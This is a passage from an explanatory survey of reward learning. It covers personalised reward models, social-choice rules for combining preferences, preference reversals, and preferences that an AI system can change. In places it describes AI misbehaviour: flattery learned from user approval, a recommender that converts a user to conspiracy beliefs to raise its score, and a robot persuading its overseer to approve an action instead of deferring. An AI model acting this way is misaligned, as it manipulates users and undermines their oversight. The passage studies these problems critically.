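times that of the response with the highest Borda count. The limit is about 1.2 for β = 1, 6.4 for β = 5 and 25 for β = 10. The guarantee weakens as people become more consistent, because consistent answers say less about how much people care.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A response that everyone finds mediocre gets a narrow distribution, and one that half the judges love and half hate gets a wide one. Disagreement between people remains however much data the developers collect, unlike the spread in an ensemble of reward models, which reflects a shortage of data.

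They tested the idea on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Judges had compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't include which standard they had used. A standard model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. That fell to 13% with a model that learned a distribution of possible scores for each response and used a value near the bottom of it. This model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model.

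Scoring responses by the bottom of the distribution gives a small group of objectors almost a veto. This works better for harmful content than for matters of taste. The distribution also doesn't show which users want which response, so a chatbot can't use it to decide which students to tell about grants.

### Disagreement or unreliability

Before customising anything, developers have to decide how to interpret disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that everyone shares one reward and that people differ only in how reliably they follow it. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate β for each kind of person, estimated from characteristics such as age or expertise. β can be zero, or negative for people who tend to choose the worse response.

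This is reasonable for factual questions, where an expert's answer should count for more, but much less so for the 60/40 example. If people in the minority share a recorded characteristic, the method can explain their answers by giving them a negative β, which treats what they want as a mistake. The comparisons can't show whether this is right, just as the choice of chocolate ice cream couldn't show whether the person was rational or self-defeating.

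### Inferring a description of each user

When people want different things, an assistant can try to infer which group a user belongs to. If it knows only about the 60/40 split and can't ask, it should give a new user answer B, since A loses 1.4 points on average. It could instead show the user both answers once and then keep giving the kind they chose. With β = 1, a user who picks A is 99.4% likely to belong to the majority, and one who picks B is 71% likely to belong to the minority. Following the user's choice gains an average of 0.43 points per answer over always giving B, compared with 0.6 for an assistant that always knew the user's group.

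In practice, the assistant has no list of groups to work from. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) have the system learn its own description of each user. One neural network, the encoder, converts a few of a person's comparisons into a probability distribution over possible values of z, a short list of numbers. A second network takes z as an extra input when it scores a response, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into predicted choices.

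The two networks train together, so z encodes information that helps predict a person's other answers. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed prior, so the estimate for each user stays uncertain unless their answers justify more confidence. Beyond the comparisons themselves, the method needs only a record of which ones came from the same person.

The learned rewards can have very different scales for different values of z, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the option to the others in the data, which is a Borda count for a single kind of user. A robot can also use the uncertainty in z to choose informative questions, which halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance in simulated control tasks.

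For language models, the researchers simulated two users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, and removed the comparisons on which they agreed. A standard reward model built on Llama 2 predicted 47% of the choices correctly, about as well as guessing, while the new method predicted 76%. With four simulated users and a smaller model, the new method raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. A new user would have to answer two to eight survey questions. The method still beat the standard model when a quarter of those answers were wrong.

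### Tests of personalised reward models

Simulated users make personalisation look easier than it is, because they are perfectly consistent and researchers often design them to disagree with one another. Some experiments in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) use publicly available reward models as simulated users.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Two came from simulated users, six in one and eight in the other, and the third came from five real people who compared summaries of online posts. The simple approach of training a separate reward model for each user did well. The best method combined what a user said with patterns shared by all users, and was up to 6% more accurate. But for the five real people, nearly all the methods, including the standard model, performed about equally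 well. Each of these people agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, so there was little to personalise.

The averages also hid differences in how well the methods worked for one simulated user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The standard model did poorly for this user and a separate reward model did well, but the method with the best average only partly captured what they wanted. Sharing information between users improves predictions for typical people but can skew predictions for unusual people towards the majority's preferences.

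A separate model for each person also needs more data than most people provide. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds a written description of each user from that user's past choices. This was possible for 59% of the training examples in one set of conversations and 18% in another, because the remaining users had given too little feedback. The descriptions made language models significantly better at judging what a user would prefer, but improved trained reward models only slightly.

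*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from 2,830 people. Each question came with two responses, one that covered the points the person cared about and one that deliberately avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right response 76% of the time in its best subject area. Reward models built for personalisation did worse, and the method of Poddar and colleagues scored between 58% and 67%. This wasn't quite a fair test of that method, which learns from several answers, because each person in the benchmark asked only one question. Giving ordinary reward models the user's raw history lowered their accuracy, but it helped when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted from the answer.

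Even 76% may overstate how well the models can judge what a particular user wants. None of them saw the user's history in the main test, so they must have relied on the general quality of the responses. Human raters gave the rejected responses between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with about 4.9 for the others, and a model could use that difference without knowing anything about the user.

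Two studies of real people suggest different conclusions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, which the system used to learn weights for a set of ready-made reward functions. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models infer facts about 50 real users from 550 past conversations. The models often inferred too much, for instance that someone "is learning French" because they had once asked for a translation. The models judged 40% to 60% of the facts relevant to a new request, while human annotators chose about 20%. Even when the models received only facts that the annotators thought relevant, the annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised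 responses no better than generic ones. Reward models trained on these judgements reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The annotators agreed with one another only about that well, so the task may have no single right answer.

The volunteers in the first study answered questions designed to reveal their preferences, and they judged the results themselves. In the second, the system relied on old conversations, and strangers judged the results. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that asking users a few direct questions works better than guessing from their chat history.

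### Flattery and privacy

A reward model fitted to one user's approval also learns what flatters that user. *Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, argues that when judges reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement. It cites updates that OpenAI withdrew after they made its models too flattering. Knowing more about the user can make this worse. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that remember their users, distinguishes between accepting a user's false claims, confirming memories that the assistant has no record of, and always taking the user's side in moral disputes.

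*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models agreed with users more when they had a stored profile of the user. This didn't happen with GPT-5.1, so developers can evidently prevent it. An assistant can consider a user's view of a problem and still disagree. To learn to do this from feedback, it needs judgements of how its advice turned out as well as of whether the user liked it.

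Personalisation also requires information that people may not want to share. Poddar and colleagues' method doesn't require users to give their age or income, but a student who wants to read about Pell Grants has more or less revealed their family's income. Zhang and colleagues recommend that users control what a system remembers and when it uses it. They also removed many false inferences by using a small model to check each inferred fact against the conversation and send doubtful ones back for revision. In a test on 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

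### Limits that users shouldn't remove

Some parts of the reward should stay the same for everyone. When Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on individual users' preferences, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. In one of the two datasets where this happened, the simulated users differed only in the style, detail and level of expertise they liked, so none of them had asked for a less safe model. Training on personal taste had weakened what the model learned earlier.

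A natural solution is to split the reward into a shared part and a personal part, and let a user's feedback change only the personal part. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that developers can learn a shared penalty for unsafe behaviour from ordinary users, provided they all prefer safe behaviour. But the fitted reward also included preferences that weren't shared. When the majority supplied ten times as much data as everyone else, the reward model gave too high a score to the majority's favourite target.

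Adding the shared and personal parts of the reward may not be enough. If the shared part deducts 10 points for revealing a stranger's address and a stalker's personal part adds 15, the assistant will reveal it. A firm rule that removes such responses before scoring avoids this problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large collection of preferences, similarly treats the ability to represent diverse preferences as an intermediate step and doesn't recommend that models follow all of them.

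Other people often have to live with what a user asks for, and the stalker is an extreme case. A passenger in a hurry might gain 1 point when the car passes close to cyclists, while the cyclists lose 5. Even if the car learns accurately from the passenger's comparisons, it won't learn about the cyclists' loss. Personalisation works best where each person can have a different outcome without affecting anyone else. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them.

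### Ways of combining preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, offers several rules, and they disagree even in the two small examples above:

| Rule | Answers A and B | Five people choosing a colour |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | B | Can't tell from rankings |
| Borda count | A | Red |
| Head-to-head majority | A | Blue |
| Follow one person chosen at random | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Blue 60% of the time, red 40% |
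| Best result for the worst-off person | A or B, depending on the baseline | Can't tell from rankings |

Maximising the average benefit takes account of how much people care, but it requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses. One person's choices between gambles can show how much they value some outcomes relative to others, but not whether a point on that person's scale is worth as much as a point on someone else's.

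A rule that protects the worst-off person also needs a common baseline. If we measure outcomes as changes from answer B, everyone is at 0 under B and some people are at −5 under A, so the rule picks B. If we measure from A instead, some people are at −1 under B, so the rule picks A. Worst-case planning in Lavaland depended on the choice of baseline in the same way.

Majority rule needs neither a scale nor a baseline, but sometimes it produces no winner, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A maximal lottery handles this by choosing an option at random, with probabilities that no other lottery can beat in a head-to-head vote. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Gölz and colleagues proved a result about Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on this idea. When each person supplies one comparison,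 the method gives essentially the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit. But the guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so a particular group may still do badly. Brodkey and Tamez therefore look for guarantees that hold for many overlapping groups at once.

People may also lie to get the result they want. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could pretend to like red least. Blue would then have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4, so they would get blue instead of red. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who judge a language model's responses have the same incentive if they understand how the developers use their judgements. Following one person chosen at random removes this incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies this rule as its main example of one that lying can't exploit.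 The drawback is that the rule picks answer A 60% of the time, and the minority then loses 5 points.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding more varied voices doesn't by itself solve these problems, because the rule that combines them can still leave a minority with little influence. Dong and colleagues object that a few researchers and companies now decide what language models should aim for, and they see personalisation as a way to give users more say. They also warn that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles and deepen political divisions. Even with personalised models, developers would choose whose comparisons to collect, which limits to impose and how to settle conflicts between users.

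## Whether a person has one fixed true reward

A person can also give answers that no single reward function explains. The methods described so far assume that the person has a fixed true reward and treat such answers as errors. Some critics reply that a person may have no fixed reward, and others that a reward is the wrong thing to look for.

### Answers that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

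Of the students, 127 (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. If the same values determined both their choices and their prices, they would usually have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Carelessness can't explain this pattern. In the best fit of a model with one true preference and random slips, the two possible reversals are equally common. But students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all responses, and chose the long shot and priced the safe bet higher in 3.1%.

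Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot much more than the price of a safe bet. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the prize influences them less.

The effect survives when people play for their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players completed 53 games. Among bets that were favourable on average, players chose the safe bet 229 times and later put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases (81%). They made the opposite reversal in only 25 of 255 cases (10%). The corresponding reversal also appeared with unfavourable bets, which people price by starting from the amount they could lose. This rules out the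 explanation that players asked high prices just to keep playing.

A robot that learned from these people's choices would often infer the opposite ranking from one that learned from their prices. Giving each robot more of the same kind of data would only make it more confident in its ranking.

The best reply is that one set of values can produce both answers if the human model accounts for how people set prices. In a further experiment from 1971, with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had three times chosen a safe bet over a long shot. His prices averaged 400 points for the safe bet, whose prize was 400, and 567 for the long shot, whose prize was 1,600. Suppose he valued the bets at 390 and 380 points, but set each price by starting at the prize and moving only 85% of the way down to his true value. He would then choose the safe bet and name prices of about 392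 and 563.

This explanation fits his behaviour well, but so does the opposite one, in which his prices show his values and an excessive liking for safe odds distorts his choices. As with the choice of chocolate over vanilla, we can't separate his values from his bias by looking at his behaviour alone.

Asking people to reflect on inconsistent choices might show whether they have one fixed true reward. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the real-payoff experiment and pointed out that they had preferred the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after learning that an experimenter could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet, buy that back for less, and repeat the cycle until they had no points left. Two refused to change anything. Most of the students evidently came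 to see the reversal as a mistake. However, the interviewers had become steadily more insistent, so the conversation may have influenced some of the revised answers as much as the way the question was asked influenced the first ones.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, offer more direct evidence that varying answers can come from one reward. In their driving game, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. A short clip of a car collecting coins may show a higher score than a clip of a car driving efficiently towards the goal, so people can reasonably prefer either, depending on whether they judge the score or the decisions. The researchers shifted people's answers towards either standard by displaying the relevant quantity or by training people to use it. Rewording the question also worked,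 but only in some settings. However, the game's rules set the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that people have a similar reward to consult about their own lives.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people have no fixed true reward for many of the questions used to train language models. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will give almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent judges from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping any group of judges would change some verdicts, but they also found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, which averaging over more judges won't correct.

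Inconsistent answers can still be informative. Someone who prefers response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, which the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 represents as a difference of 1.1 points. But the formula gives the same 1.1 points if the person has no view and picks A 75% of the time because it usually appears first. The objection that people construct their preferences when asked therefore still holds for unfamiliar and value-laden questions. It is much weaker for questions on which people already have stable views, such as which of two responses is clearly better written.

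### Preferences that the agent can change

Even a person with settled views may change them, and a system that talks to the person every day may be the cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges things. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's action affects the next θ as well as the next state of the world:

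P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

A person can score the same event differently in different states of mind. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the model doesn't determine what the agent should do.

In their main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views if the system stops. The original Bob gives 10 points to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him a conspiracy theory. The converted Bob gives −100 and +100. Over ten steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

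| Who judges | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The last row is close to what a system earns when it maximises clicks over time. It loses 100 points on the first recommendation, then earns 100 on each of the remaining nine because Bob has changed. Converting him is the best way to raise the score, so the system can end up doing it without any goal concerning his beliefs.

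Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows some of these rules' faults. In it, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he took it up.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
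| Final | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the agent | Still pushes Derek into poetry, and can't aim for any better development |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence on their development allowed | Often permits only inaction |
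| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait, and can't carry out long plans |
| Privileged | One state of mind that the designer selects | Somebody has to justify the selection, and it may still push Derek into poetry |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind the person could reach | Permits only inaction in Bob's case |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as having no agent. Among those policies, it picks one for which no alternative would benefit one version without making another worse off. This protects both Bobs, but they disagree so completely that the system cannot act. The rule might also prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from acting, although both are meant to change people.

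A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to spend weeks changing someone's tastes, but it also doesn't account for the trust it loses by serving clickbait. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly for that reason.

A richer description of the state can restore a single reward function, but the designer must first choose a rule for scoring whole trajectories. If the state includes Bob's state of mind, one function can give −100 to showing the original Bob a conspiracy theory and +100 to showing it to the converted Bob. That function follows the real-time rule, under which the system converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues agree that a single function is possible, and they prove that any rule for scoring whole trajectories can become an ordinary reward function if the state records everything that has happened so far. The resulting function gives 0 points until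 the last step and then the full score.

The designer also can't determine the right rule from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a fitness assistant that can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she is exercising. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and the recommendation system not to show Bob conspiracy theories, but no rule that uses only the scores can recommend both.

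A stronger reply appeals to what a person would want if better informed. If the converted Bob believes false claims, the agent can estimate how he would judge the recommendations with accurate beliefs, and that judgement would probably favour the original Bob's preferences. The same approach covers people who are still learning what they like. It doesn't settle the case of Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. Learning more might not change his mind, and then he would be fully informed both when he chose to be a poet and when he was later unhappy as one.

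So the objection still holds when a change in what someone wants isn't the correction of a mistake. In practice, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, this means we can't tell from a high approval score whether a system served people's wishes or changed them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves. But their example may not apply to a system that selects everything it says to maximise a score, which friends and teachers don't usually do.

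### Aims that one number can't rank

A reward function is usually scalar, meaning it gives a single number, and Markovian, meaning the number depends only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that such functions can't express three classes of aims, except in special cases. Their standard is demanding because the function must rank all policies correctly, not only pick the best one.

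Researchers have proved that a single reward function works for a task with several objectives only if the aim amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a robot can clean either the kitchen or the bedroom each day, and its owner wants the more neglected room cleaned as often as possible. Always cleaning the same room is bad because the other never gets cleaned. Choosing a room at random each day is better because each gets cleaned half the time. But if a clean kitchen earns k points and a clean bedroom earns b, the random policy earns an average of (k + b)/2 a day. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so no choice of k and b makes the random policy score higher than both of the others.

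The second class involves caution about risk. Someone may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this by giving each extra point less value than the last. If value is the square root of points, for example, the certain prize is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can express this diminishing value for all trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Any reward function that keeps the original order of the trajectories can only rescale the returns or shift them by a constant. Rewards add up along a trajectory, and a Markovian reward for the next 5 points can't depend on how many the agent already has.

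Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks. These depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot can follow the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state" without ever going back. A penalty for entering the pantry expresses this instruction in a house where the pantry door locks behind the robot, but if the door opens from both sides, the penalty keeps the robot out for no reason. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can express a modal task in any one known environment, but that no single reward function can do so in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what the agent could do.

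Putting more information in the state resolves much of this. If the state records which room the robot cleaned last, the reward can include a point for switching, and the best policy is then to alternate. If the state includes the number of points so far and timing doesn't matter, the first 5 points can be worth 2.24 and the next 5 only 0.93. A robot with a map can work out whether it could get back from the pantry and use the answer as a feature. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. That is a serious problem for an agent that learns by trial and error in an unfamiliar place, but a less serious one for the many inference methods that already plan with a model of the environment.

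Memory and maps can't supply a comparison that the person has never made. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would decide the choice, but it may not. A scalar reward can't represent this, because it must either rank the two options or make them equal.

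An agent could keep several reward functions and rank one option above another only when all the functions agree. This resembles ordinary uncertainty about the reward but calls for different behaviour. An uncertain agent expects that enough questions will reveal the person's true reward. If the person doesn't have one, the agent may keep asking until it gets an answer, and then mistake a view that its own questions produced for the true reward.

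### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They say people's preferences come from their values and reasons, so a record of preferences leaves out what an assistant needs to decide how to act in a new situation. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

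Developers usually ask the judges who rate a chatbot's responses a question such as how well each response follows the instructions. The answer measures how good the response is as an example of its kind, which may differ from what the judge personally wants. For example, a judge who finds a topic dull can still recognise a good explanation of it. On this view, RLHF teaches the chatbot a standard of good assistance, and nobody had a true reward in their head for it to recover.

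Their ideal assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without deciding which is best. It lets people's values develop but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

Such standards can settle cases that preferences leave open. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user with health problems tells an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order fast food. Even if the assistant knows exactly what the user wanted both times, it lacks a rule for when an earlier commitment overrides a later request. People could agree on one, such as requiring a day's notice to cancel the commitment.

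The best reply is that norms don't replace inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and that reward functions suit limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade one thing off against another. The assistant also has to learn the norms, largely from human judgements, which have the same weaknesses as people's other answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that training captures people's judgements at only one point in time.

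Agreeing on rules raises the same difficulty as agreeing on outcomes, because different people's views still have to be combined. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that the procedure may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating hold them. It calls for a minimum standard that no agreement could override, which leaves open who would set it. Another risk is paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accepts that the standards of a role may sometimes override people's preferences in order to support them better, and a user overruled for their own good may reasonably question who agreed to this.

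Norms therefore supplement reward inference more than they replace it. But the objection does succeed against the idea that an assistant's only duty is to maximise one user's inferred reward.

### Where the assumption is safe

A true reward can still be useful in a model even when nobody believes it literally exists. When a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, its owner's view of the rug is unlikely to change during the trip, and the robot has little opportunity to influence it. Assuming the owner has a fixed penalty for each rug cell lets the robot combine evidence from the owner's walk, push and answer into one estimate of that penalty.

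Developers can partly test whether a given question is like this. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and under different wordings, predict what people do, and fit with their related attitudes. These checks can't detect every problem, since a judge may consistently apply an unintended meaning of "helpful". They also can't rule out that the agent influenced a stable preference, because a converted Bob could pass all of them.

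Whether a person has one fixed true reward also affects why an assistant that advises them over many years should defer to them. In the off-switch game, a robot benefits from waiting for the person's decision because the person knows what the action is worth. If the person has no settled view, waiting may not provide that information. If the robot can shape the person's view, it may do better by persuading them to approve an action than by choosing a good one. The reason to defer is then that the decision belongs to the person. Designers would have to build that in as a norm, because it doesn't follow from uncertainty about a reward.
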